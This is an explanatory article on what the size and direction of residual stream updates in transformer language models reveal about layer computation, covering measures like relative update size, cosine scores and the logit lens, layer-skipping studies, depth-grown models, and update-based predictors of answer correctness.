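# What the Size of Residual Stream Updates Shows About How Much a Transformer Computes

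## The residual stream and ways to measure an update

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds another vector to the one it receives, and after the last layer the model converts the running total into probabilities for the next token. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, call the running total the residual stream. The vector a layer adds is that layer's update.

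The length of an update is easy to measure, and researchers have used it to choose which layers to delete, to compare easy inputs with hard ones, and to argue about whether deep models make good use of their depth. Whether a longer update means that a layer computes more depends on the arithmetic of the network and on what one means by computing.

### From a token to a prediction

The model starts by looking up each token's embedding, a learned vector with hundreds of coordinates in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the residual stream and described it as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. They think of it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and layers influence one another only through what they add to it.

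Each layer has two sublayers, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from their streams, multiplies the sum by a matrix, and adds the result to the token's stream. The MLP treats each token separately. In its basic form, it multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width.

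Most language models use the pre-norm arrangement, in which each sublayer works from a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output to the original. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the steps. If h is a token's stream on entering a layer, then:

- a = Attention(Norm(h))
- h′ = h + a
- m = MLP(Norm(h′))
- h″ = h′ + m

The attention step also uses the normalised streams of the earlier tokens. The vector h″ enters the next layer. The sublayers' updates are a and m, and the whole layer's update is their sum, a + m = h″ − h. Because the network only adds to the stream, whatever a layer writes stays there until another layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this, clearing space that other layers had filled.

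Norm usually stands for root mean square normalisation, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* as a form of layer normalisation that takes less computation. It divides every coordinate of a vector x by RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n) and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, the gain. If all the coordinates double, the RMS also doubles and the result stays the same. The division therefore discards the vector's length and keeps its direction.

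After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

The sublayers and the output matrix therefore use only the direction of the stream, not its length. An update can turn the stream, which changes what every later step receives. It can also change the stream's length, which has no immediate effect but determines how far the next update of a given length will turn the stream. Introductory accounts often leave normalisation out of the notation, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, does for simplicity. This does little harm when the aim is to trace which component wrote what, but it hides that later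 steps use only the stream's direction, which is the most important fact for interpreting update lengths.

Some recent models depart from these equations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model family with a residual stream several times wider than the vector its layers work on. Between layers, the model mixes the parallel parts of the stream using a matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to one. The difference between the stream before and after a layer therefore includes the mixing as well as the layer's own output, so subtraction no longer isolates the update. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of this design, notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. The measures below are for the ordinary pre-norm case.

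### Measures taken at a single layer

The simplest measure is the absolute update length, |h″ − h|, which is the Euclidean length of what the layer added. *Process then Retrieve* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, averages this length separately over image tokens and text tokens. It also compares the sublayers by computing the attention share, |a| / (|a| + |m|). Absolute length does not account for the existing length of the stream or distinguish erasing old content from adding new content. The shares can also mislead when the sublayers' updates cancel. If attention adds (3, 0) and the MLP adds (−3, 0), each sublayer gets a share of one half although the layer leaves the stream unchanged.

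Relative update size is the length of the update divided by the length of the stream it is added to. Csordás and colleagues use |a + m| / |h| for a layer, |a| / |h| for attention and |m| / |h + a| for the MLP. This ratio comes closer to measuring the update's effect on later layers than its length alone, because normalisation makes an update of length 1 count for more in a stream of length 10 than in one of length 100. However, the ratio doesn't measure direction, and it can fall even when the layer's output stays the same length, because the stream tends to lengthen from early to late layers (norm growth).

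Papers define the relative size of an update differently, and the difference can matter. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on shrinking models by deleting layers, tested a version from earlier work that divides the update's length by the stream's length after the update instead of before it. The two ratios nearly agree when the update is short compared with the stream. But if an update cancels nine tenths of the stream, the ratio is 0.9 using the length before the update and 9 using the length after it.

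The cosine between the update and the stream compares their directions. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposed. Csordás and colleagues interpret a positive value as strengthening features already present, a negative value as erasing them, and a value near zero as writing something new. They caution that models probably store many features in overlapping directions, in which case this interpretation may not hold. They also caution that if a layer erases or strengthens some features while writing others, the cosine does not show the new ones.

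Values near zero are also hard to interpret. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so noise would also count as "new". In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) found updates roughly perpendicular to the stream at all depths in eight models of the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families. They averaged the absolute value of the cosine, which keeps positive and negative values from cancelling but no longer distinguishes strengthening from erasing. The cosine also doesn't measure size, so a tiny update and an enormous one in the same direction get the same value.

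The cosine score compares the layer's input with its output: one minus the cosine between h and h″, averaged over tokens. Men and colleagues introduced it under the name Block Influence. A score near zero means that the layer barely turned the stream. Size and direction both enter into it. If r is the relative update size and c the cosine of the update with the stream, the cosine between input and output is

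(1 + rc) / √(1 + 2rc + r²).

For a perpendicular update (c = 0), the score is about r²/2 when r is small. A relative size of 0.2 gives a score of about 0.02, and a relative size of 0.1 gives about 0.005. Halving the update cuts the score to about a quarter, so a chart of cosine scores makes small updates look much smaller than a chart of relative sizes does.

These four quantities can be computed from the vectors around one layer, without running the rest of the network. This takes little compute, but the quantities cannot reflect what later layers do with the update. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) proves that for any set of distinct labelled inputs and any positive number ε, however small, there is a transformer that answers every input correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has a cosine score of exactly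 ε. Removing that layer makes every answer wrong.

The construction requires later layers to amplify the small change and other layers to make large changes in coordinates that don't affect the answer, which raises those other layers' scores. It proves that such networks exist, but does not by itself show how often training produces them.

### The logit lens

The logit lens shows how an update changes the model's prediction. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer, as though no layers remained, to get a next-token distribution for that depth. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using the version of GPT-2 with about 1.6 billion parameters, which has 48 layers, a stream of 1,600 coordinates and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The intermediate distributions mostly made sense as guesses, and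 they moved gradually towards the final one, often coming close to it well before the last layer.

Researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how close the lens's distribution q is to the final distribution p. It is the sum over all tokens of p · log(p/q), in bits if the logarithm is base 2. It is zero when the distributions match and grows as q gives less probability to tokens that p favours. The fall in KL divergence from one layer to the next indicates how far the layer's update moved the lens's prediction towards the final one. As nostalgebraist's post acknowledges, KL divergence is not a distance. It changes when p and q are swapped and does not obey the triangle inequality, so the falls do not add up to the length of a path.

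*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) explains what the logit lens assumes. The final stream equals the stream at the chosen layer plus all later updates, and the logit lens sets those updates to zero. If they have a consistent non-zero average, which later parts of the network can come to rely on, leaving them out skews the reading. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average lens distribution differed from the average final distribution by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same measure gave 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction at more than half the layers was often the input token.

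The logit lens can also miss information that a layer holds in a form the output matrix cannot use yet. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed the tuned lens, which trains a matrix and an offset for each layer to map the intermediate stream into the form the last layer uses. Its predictions were consistently better than the logit lens's and much less biased. Lombardo and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to two models with 32 billion parameters. From the first layer on, the corrected lens ranked the eventual output token first at about 20% of positions, while the plain logit lens almost never did so until the last phase of the network. A sudden improvement in the logit lens's predictions can therefore mean that a layer has computed something new, or only that it has converted existing information into a form the output matrix can use.

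The lens as usually applied also covers only the next token at the current position. A layer may store information there that attention uses to predict a much later token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, which partly corrects this by replacing the remaining layers with their average linear effect on the output at the current and all later positions.

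### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. The stream is (10, 0). Its RMS is √(100/2), or about 7.07, so normalisation with all gains equal to one gives (1.41, 0). The output matrix has the row (0, 5) for A and the row (0, −5) for B. Both rows are zero in the first coordinate and the stream is zero in the second, so both logits are 0 and each token has a probability of 50%.

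If the last layer adds (1, 0), the stream becomes (11, 0), which normalises to (1.41, 0) exactly as before, and the probabilities remain 50/50. If the layer instead adds (0, 1), a vector of the same length, the stream becomes (10, 1), which normalises to about (1.41, 0.14). The logits are then 0.70 and −0.70, and the probabilities are about 80/20.

| | Adding (1, 0) | Adding (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
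| Absolute update length | 1 | 1 |
| Relative update size | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cosine of update with stream | 1 | 0 |
| Cosine score | 0 | 0.005 |
| KL divergence, final distribution from logit lens before the update | 0 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Final probability of A | 50% | 80% |

Neither measure of length distinguishes the two updates. The cosine score does, but it gives the perpendicular update only 0.005, so a ranking by this score would probably place the layer among the least active in a model. A perpendicular update also doesn't always change the output probabilities. If the stream has a third coordinate and starts at (10, 0, 0), and both output rows have a zero in the third place, then adding (0, 0, 1) leaves the probabilities at 50/50, even though this update matches (0, 1, 0) on all four single-layer measures.

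The effect of an update also depends on the length of the stream. Added to (100, 0), the update (0, 1) moves the probabilities only to about 53.5/46.5. For the same reason, the update (1, 0) has a small effect if more layers follow. It lengthens the stream to 11, so a later (0, 1) brings the probabilities to 78/22 instead of 80/20.

The amplification in the proof by Hinostroza and colleagues can also be shown in two dimensions. Suppose one layer adds (0, 0.1) to (10, 0), for a cosine score of 0.00005. The next layer multiplies the second normalised coordinate by 100 and adds the product, about 1.41, to the second coordinate of the stream. The final probabilities are about 89/11. Without the first layer's update, the second layer would add zero and the probabilities would stay at 50/50. Under the logit lens, almost all of the change would appear to come from the second layer.

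### Four meanings of "how much it computes"

"How much a transformer computes" can refer to the effect on the output, the number of serial steps it uses, the difficulty of the input, or the model's confidence. Any one of these can easily change without the others.

Researchers measure a layer's effect on the output by running the model again with the layer skipped, so that its input passes unchanged to the next layer, and comparing the results. Csordás and colleagues use the length of the difference between the two lists of probabilities, while Hinostroza and colleagues use the drop in accuracy on a task. The two can disagree. If skipping a layer lowers the probability of the right answer from 90% to 60%, the probabilities have changed a lot, but accuracy is the same because the right answer is still the most likely one.

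Serial steps are operations that must happen in order because each depends on the result of the one before. To name the capital of the country where Mount Fuji stands, a model that has not memorised the answer must first find the country. An ordinary transformer has no loop over its layers, so its depth limits the number of serial steps in one pass. Ten layers that each independently raise the score of the same token form a single serial step, even if their combined effect is large.

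Difficulty is a property of the input, and researchers usually measure it independently of the model, for example by the level a mathematics dataset assigns to a problem or the number of facts the model must combine to answer a question. A problem that is hard by such a standard may require no extra computation if the answer appeared often in the model's training data.

Confidence is a property of the final distribution and is high when one token has most of the probability. In the example above, adding (0, 1) to (10, 0) raises the top probability from 50% to 80%, and then adding (0, −1) lowers it back to 50%. The two updates are equally long but have opposite effects on confidence. Low confidence also doesn't necessarily mean that the input is hard. After "the coin came up", an even split between heads and tails is correct and easy to produce.

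The amount of arithmetic would make a poor fifth meaning, because it hardly depends on how difficult the input is. An ordinary forward pass runs every layer for every token. *Visual Enhanced Depth Scaling for Multimodal Latent Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of "the" in "the cat sat", which goes through as many layers in a standard transformer as a token that requires several steps of reasoning. A layer also performs the same matrix multiplications whether it adds almost nothing to the stream or transforms it. Attention does require more arithmetic when there are more earlier tokens, but that depends on the length of the text.

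Varying the amount of computation per token requires a different design. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes transformers trained so that only a fixed number of tokens, selected by the network, take part in the attention and MLP computations of certain layers. A standard model can still use more arithmetic on a hard problem by writing a longer answer, which adds forward passes but leaves the arithmetic in each one much the same.

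There are three views of what update sizes mean. The first is that small updates mean little new computation. Csordás and colleagues conclude from relative update sizes and several other tests that the later layers of the Llama and Qwen models they studied mostly make fine adjustments to a prediction. The second is that the size and direction of updates reflect how difficult the input is and how confident the model has become. As evidence of this kind, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that updates in the Pythia models were less aligned with the stream on questions that required more steps, which it interprets as more novel computation. The third is that relative update size mostly reflects the growth of the stream. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) makes the underlying point that, under pre-norm, the sum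 grows with depth and each layer's share of it shrinks.

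## The view that small updates mean little new computation

The main evidence for this view comes from Csordás and colleagues, who asked whether deep language models use their extra layers to combine earlier results into more complex ones or only to spread the same work over more steps. They concluded that the models mostly spread the same work. They ran most of their tests on Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, using ten grade-school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They checked the main results on other Llama 3.1 models and on the Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families.

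### The drop in the middle

In Llama 3.1 70B, relative update size drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until it rises again in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B versions show the same drop. At about the same depth, the cosine between the update and the stream turns from negative to positive. If a negative cosine means erasing and a positive one means strengthening, the first half of the network mostly erases what is already in the stream and the second half mostly strengthens it. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same change of sign at a nearly constant relative depth in models of different sizes.

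The cosine score would barely show this change. Streams at neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B point in very similar directions, often with a cosine close to 1, so the score stays low throughout the model. The change appears only when one compares the update itself with the stream.

The Qwen 3 models fit this pattern less well. Their relative updates shrink less in later layers than Llama's do, especially in the 14B model. In the 32B model, relative updates are smaller in the early layers than in the late ones.

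The fall in size and the change of sign are also not fully independent evidence, because an update that points along the stream lengthens it and so makes the next update smaller relative to it. If each update is a tenth as long as the stream, forty updates perpendicular to the stream make it 1.2 times as long, while forty updates with a cosine of 0.2 to the stream make it 2.7 times as long.

### Skipping a layer

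To test whether later layers depend on a given layer, Csordás and colleagues deleted that layer's update at every token up to a chosen position and kept it at later tokens. They measured the effects only at those later tokens, which the deletion could reach only through attention. For each later layer, they divided the length of the change in its update by the length of the original update. They also measured the change in the predicted probabilities.

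Deleting a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B changed later layers considerably, while deleting one in the second half changed them little and hardly affected the predictions for future tokens. The instruction-tuned version shows the same division, although the tuning seems to make all layers somewhat more important for future predictions. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained on protein sequences, except ESM3, whose weakest layers are mainly the earliest.

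Another test replaced a token's whole stream at a chosen layer with an average stream, which removes whatever was specific to that token. Doing this in the second half of the Llama models barely changed the answer, which suggests that the model had already copied the relevant information to other positions.

A layer's influence on later tokens must decline somewhat with depth, because only the layers after it can carry its output to other tokens. The last layer has none after it, so if the text is fixed, its update at one token cannot affect the prediction at another. But this doesn't explain a sharp drop halfway through the network. Layer 45 of an 80-layer model still has 35 layers after it, more than many whole models have.

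### Comparing a shallow model with a deep one

If a deep model used its extra layers for computations that a shallow model has no room for, some of the deep model's streams should be hard to predict from the shallow model's. Csordás and colleagues tested this with two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's stream from the smaller one's, then divided the length of the error by the length of the actual stream.

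The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. For example, a layer a third of the way through the small model best predicted a layer about a third of the way through the large one. If the large model had first repeated the small model's work and then gone further, the good matches would have been concentrated in its early layers, and no layer in the small model would have predicted its later layers well. Csordás and colleagues describe the large model as more of a stretched-out version of the small one.

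They note that this result comes from a single pair of models. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, provide broader support with a different method. They gave 2,048 web texts to 24 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each text and each layer, they found the ten other texts with the most similar vectors, then measured how well the lists from different models agreed. Layers at corresponding depths agreed best in every comparison. For one text about climbing, the lists from layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had seven of ten texts in common, although the models come from different companies and have different architectures.

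Neither study shows that the match is complete. Even the best linear map can leave much of the larger model's stream unpredicted, and the unpredicted part could contain new features as well as more precise versions of old ones. Wolfram and Schein also found that the neighbours change a great deal from layer to layer within a model. For the climbing text, layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B shared none of its ten neighbours with layer 10. The layers between them span parts of both halves of the network, so the example doesn't show how much of the change the late layers made. But it is evidence against the idea that layers after the early ones change the stream very little.

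Update sizes in models of different depths also fit the idea of stretching. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the angle by which each layer turns the stream in the Pythia models, an open family trained at many sizes. The first and last layers turn it by a large angle in models of any depth. In the layers between, the average angle is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so in a model with twice as many layers, each of these middle layers turns the stream about half as far on average.

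### Why the tests are stronger together

A small relative update could mean that the layer does little. It could also mean that later layers amplify what it wrote, as in the construction by Hinostroza and colleagues, or that the stream's norm has grown so large that even a substantial update is relatively small.

Skipping a layer directly tests whether later layers amplify its update, because a layer that did so would change its own output when the update was removed. If an update has little effect because the stream is long, the later layers receive almost the same input with or without it. The result of the skipping test is then still correct, but it doesn't show why the layer has little influence. The linear maps support the same conclusion about extra depth without using update sizes.

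Qwen 3 32B shows how update size alone can mislead. Its late layers make relatively large updates, but skipping one of them still has a reduced effect on future predictions. Its early layers make smaller updates and seem not to build on one another's results from earlier tokens. They accumulate information in the stream, which the model starts to combine across tokens only at around layer 40. Ranking layers by relative update size would correctly suggest that the late layers are active, but it would not show that they have little effect on later tokens. It would also undervalue the early layers, which produce the information that the late layers use.

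### Late layers still matter for the current token

The skipping results above cover only predictions at tokens after the one where Csordás and colleagues removed a layer's update. When they also counted the prediction at that token, late layers mattered about as much as early ones. They conclude that layers in the second half of the network do important work, but mostly independently of one another, each adjusting the probabilities for the next token.

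The evidence is much better for a claim about serial steps, that late layers rarely use one another's results. Small updates in the second half do not mean that the layers there have little effect on the output.

In the two-dimensional example from earlier, suppose ten layers each add (0, 0.1) to a stream that starts at (10, 0), and that each would add the same vector whatever the others did. Together they move the probabilities from 50/50 to about 80/20. Removing any one layer leaves about 78/22 and doesn't change the other nine updates, so the ten layers amount to one serial step.

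Liu and colleagues suggest why a model would have many such layers. If ℓ layers each make an estimate, and their errors are independent with variance σ², the error of the average has variance σ²/ℓ. For small errors, the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) is proportional to the squared error, so the part of the loss that comes from limited depth should fall roughly as 1/ℓ. They fitted a formula to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained at many sizes to study scaling, and found that this part fell as ℓ to the power −1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent.

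Smaller steps along a smooth path could also produce shrinking angles. Neighbouring updates should then point in similar directions, but Liu and colleagues found only weak correlations between them. They did not consider this decisive because they had no reference value for how strong the correlation should be, so they trained small networks without attention to imitate a 128-layer one. When the layers of the imitated network had unrelated weights, and so no smooth path existed, the 1/ℓ pattern appeared consistently.

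Averaging would also explain why depth helps even if late layers don't build on one another. Csordás and colleagues analysed 132 base models from a public leaderboard and found that depth significantly predicted performance after accounting for width (p < 0.0001). They still call the late layers' work apparently wasteful, since only the top few probabilities matter in most practical uses. But pretraining trains a model to get the whole distribution right, so it is not surprising that the model uses layers for this.

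The refinement can also matter for later tokens. The skipping test keeps the text fixed, but a model writing an answer reads each token it produces, so if a late layer changes one token, everything after it can change too. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found a difference of this kind when removing layers. Most layers seemed dispensable when the researchers scored only the likelihood of given answers, but middle and deep layers proved indispensable for reasoning and long-range coherence when the model had to generate text.

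### What the cosine and the maxima can hide

Csordás and colleagues' caveat about overlapping features (superposition) matters because overlap can make adding a new feature look like changing an existing one. Suppose feature A points along (1, 0) and feature B along (0.3, 0.95), and the stream contains only A. A layer that writes only B produces an update whose cosine with the stream is 0.3. The usual reading would be that the layer strengthened an existing feature, but it added a new one. If B pointed along (−0.3, 0.95), the update would be read as erasing A.

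Their other caveat, about new features that the cosine doesn't reveal, applies even without overlap. An update of (−3, 1) to the stream (10, 0) has a cosine of −0.95 and looks like almost pure erasure, although it also writes something new in the second coordinate. Updates that are mostly perpendicular to the stream may be more common. The share of an update's squared length that lies along the stream is the square of the cosine, which is only 9% at a cosine of 0.3. The other 91% is perpendicular to the stream, and we can't learn anything about it from the cosine's sign. The sign's change from negative to positive in the middle of the network is a real change in the average direction of updates, but it doesn't establish that late layers have stopped writing new features.

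The skipping results have a different weakness because they report the largest effect across all the examples and positions tested. A small maximum shows that no token in those prompts showed a large effect, but a single unusual token can produce a large maximum. The contrast between the two halves of the network may therefore overstate how much early layers matter for a typical token. Ten maths problems also leave out most of what a language model does, so skipping a late layer needed only for translation, for example, could have little effect on any of them.

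Skipping one layer at a time can also miss what several layers do together. If two layers can supply the same information, removing one may change little even though removing both changes a lot. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) examined windows of adjacent layers and found that coordination between them forms during training and contributes substantially to the output. This counts against any general claim that deep models only accumulate independent refinements. However, the study mostly didn't measure coordination between distant layers. It also shares a problem with all skipping experiments, because removing layers gives the remaining ones inputs they would not normally receive.

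### Models that grow during training

Weak late layers may be a result of how developers usually train models, not an unavoidable feature of deep transformers. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, compared ordinary models with models that had gained layers during training. (The "curse of depth" is a name for the small contribution of late layers in pre-norm transformers.)

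Kapl and colleagues used a method called MIDAS, from *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024). Training starts with a four-layer model. The method later copies the middle block of four layers and inserts the copy next to the original, and the two blocks become different as training continues. Five such insertions produce a 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, and each stage of training lasts longer than the one before. They also proposed a variant, LIDAS, which copies the four layers around the exact middle of the network. The finished models have the same architecture as the ordinary model but take about 77% as much arithmetic to train.

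The table gives the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter models. Reasoning primitives are simple synthetic tasks, such as copying words or finding the value of c given a = 3 and c = a.

| | Ordinary training | MIDAS | LIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text (lower is better) | 1.96 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| Maths word problems, % correct | 13.75 | 16.07 | 18.59 |
| Reasoning primitives, % correct | 34.84 | 40.88 | 47.34 |
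| Maths word problems after extra maths training | 23.28 | 24.01 | 24.60 |
| Reasoning primitives after extra maths training | 42.77 | 55.46 | 53.00 |

The models predict ordinary text equally well but use their layers differently. Kapl and colleagues used the tuned lens to read an answer from each layer on a variable-assignment task. The ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while both grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also reduced the grown models' performance more, and they had higher depth scores, Csordás and colleagues' measure of how late in the network the influential layers are.

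Growth also left a repeating pattern in the update sizes. Within each block of four layers in the middle of the network, the relative size of the attention update rises from the first layer to the last. But removing the second layer usually disrupts later computation the most, and the third layer draws directly on almost all the layers before it. The layer with the largest attention update is therefore usually not the one the rest of the network depends on most, although this compares update sizes for attention alone with the effects of removing whole layers.

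It's less clear that greater use of late layers caused the better reasoning scores. The advantage on maths word problems almost disappeared after extra maths training. Kapl and colleagues also tested LayerNorm-Scaling, which shrinks the normalised input to deeper layers to limit the growth of the stream. This made late layers less important in their models, but the score on reasoning primitives still rose from 34.84% to 44.38%. A follow-up, *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026), found that the stream also lengthens more slowly in the LIDAS model than in the ordinary one, which could by itself give late updates more influence.

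Results for models with 360 million parameters were less consistent. On reasoning primitives, MIDAS scored below ordinary training in one run (28.18% against 30.06%) and above it in another with a different random seed (34.08% against 29.92%). On questions that combine several facts, only MIDAS had a higher depth score than the ordinary model.

Changing the architecture can also increase how much late layers contribute. *DepthBench* (2026) compared ways of connecting layers by measuring how strongly each layer affects the ones after it, leaving out the first quarter of the network. In a 32-layer pre-norm model, about 1% of these effects exceeded 0.45. The share was 7% with hyper-connections, which use several parallel streams, and about 16% with attention residuals, which let each layer set the weight of each earlier layer's output.

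## The view that update size reflects difficulty and confidence

Csordás and colleagues compared layers with one another. Other researchers compare inputs to see whether the stream takes a different path through the layers when a question is hard or when the model is about to answer wrongly. If it does, researchers could use the model's internal vectors to catch likely mistakes without knowing the right answer.

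Most of this research tests whether a measure predicts correctness, because datasets supply the right answers. Correctness is related to difficulty and confidence but is not the same as either. Models fail more often on hard questions but still get some of them right. A model can also be confidently wrong. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer to a maths question.

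### Chain-of-Embedding

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, proposed a score that needs no training and no labelled answers. They reasoned by analogy with people, who often reach wrong answers by quick intuition and right ones by slower deliberation. The model first writes its answer. The calculation then has four steps:

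1. At each depth, average the streams of all the tokens in the answer. This gives a chain of vectors from h₀ (the embeddings) to h_L (the output of the last layer).
2. For each pair of neighbouring vectors, compute the length of the change, M, and the angle between them, A.
3. Divide each M by the distance from h₀ to h_L, and each A by the angle between h₀ and h_L.
4. Subtract the second ratio from the first at each layer, and average the results over the layers.

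The result is a score called CoE-R. Because of the division in step 3, the length part of the score measures how roundabout the path is and does not depend on the overall size of the updates. For example, if the chain goes from (2, 0) to (5, 4) to (8, 0), each step has length 5, so the path is 10 long, while the direct distance is 6. The ratio is about 1.67, and it would be the same if every vector were twice as long.

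In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the paths for right answers were more roundabout than those for wrong answers and had smaller relative angles. This fits the analogy with deliberation but fits less well with the idea that hard questions produce larger updates. Models fail more often on hard questions, so if difficulty made the paths longer, wrong answers should tend to have longer paths.

Wang and colleagues proposed a second score, CoE-C, without the division. They represent each layer as an arrow in a plane with length M and angle A, average the arrows, and take the length of the result. When the angles are similar from layer to layer, CoE-C is nearly equal to the average M. For example, if all the angles lie between 10° and 40°, CoE-C is at least 96% of the average M.

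They tested both scores on seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, against ten other methods that need no labels. Some of these methods use the model's own stated confidence, some use the probabilities of the output tokens, and some compare several answers to the same question. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the seven models.

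| Subject area | CoE-R | CoE-C | Best of the ten other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 (spread of token probabilities) |
| Reasoning | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 (spread of token probabilities) |
| Knowledge | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 (agreement between answers to altered prompts) |
| Reading comprehension | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 (spread of hidden states over several answers) |

The scores are consistently better than the alternatives, but outside mathematics they still rank about a third of the pairs wrongly. They also transfer better than a detector that needs labels. On Llama 3 8B, a detector trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored 0.83 on that dataset, compared with 0.75 for CoE-C. On three mathematics and reasoning datasets, the trained detector fell slightly below chance, while CoE-C scored between 0.60 and 0.75.

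Length alone accounts for much of CoE-C's success. When Wang and colleagues left out the angles, the AUROC stayed within 0.025 of CoE-C's in every subject area for three of the four models. For the fourth, Llama 2, it dropped by 0.09 on reading comprehension. This is the best evidence in their work that the size of updates, and not just the shape of the path, carries information about correctness.

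But M is calculated by averaging the streams over tokens first, so it measures the length of the average update rather than the average of the individual lengths. If one token's update is (1, 0) and another's is (−1, 0), M is zero even though both streams changed.

This also makes the score depend on the answer's length. If updates of length 1 pointed in unrelated directions, their average would have a length of about 0.1 over 100 tokens and 0.05 over 400. Real tokens share part of their updates, which weakens the effect, but a longer answer could still get a lower CoE-C for this reason alone. Longer answers are often wrong, and none of the ten methods in the comparison simply counted tokens.

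### Changes between layers and between tokens

Furuya and Tanimura (2026) did include a token count in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*. They also tested plain average update length, computing the length for each token before averaging. Five of their seven models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

Their own measure, StALT, combines the length of each layer's update with the distance between a token's stream and the previous token's stream at the same depth. At each token, they apply softmax to the update lengths to get weights, then use these weights to average the distances over layers. They then average the results over all tokens in the answer.

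The softmax concentrates weight on the layers with the longest updates. If two layers make updates of length 20 and 10, the first gets more than 99.99% of the weight. For the Qwen3 and gpt-oss models, using only the layer with the longest update gave the same AUROC to four decimal places. In these models, StALT therefore measures how much the stream differs from one token to the next at the layer with the largest update. No layer adds that difference to the stream, so it is not an update, and update size only determines the layer at which StALT measures it.

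The table gives AUROCs on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The last two models are the ones without reasoning training.

| Model | Fewer tokens | Average update length | CoE-C | StALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
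| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Average update length barely predicted whether the reasoning models' answers were right. In the other two models, right answers had shorter updates than wrong ones. The split was clearer on the easier GSM8K problems, where the AUROC was 0.60 to 0.68 for the reasoning models but 0.26 and 0.38 for the others. An AUROC of 0.26 is as informative as one of 0.74 if you know the relationship is reversed, but finding that out requires labelled answers. Because the direction differs between models, there is no general rule that larger updates mean a better (or worse) chance of being right.

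CoE-C also reversed for the Qwen3 models, although it had reached 0.77 on mathematics with the older Qwen2-7B in Wang and colleagues' tests. On Llama 3.1 8B, CoE-C and average update length gave opposite results, so the outcome depends heavily on whether one averages over tokens before or after measuring length.

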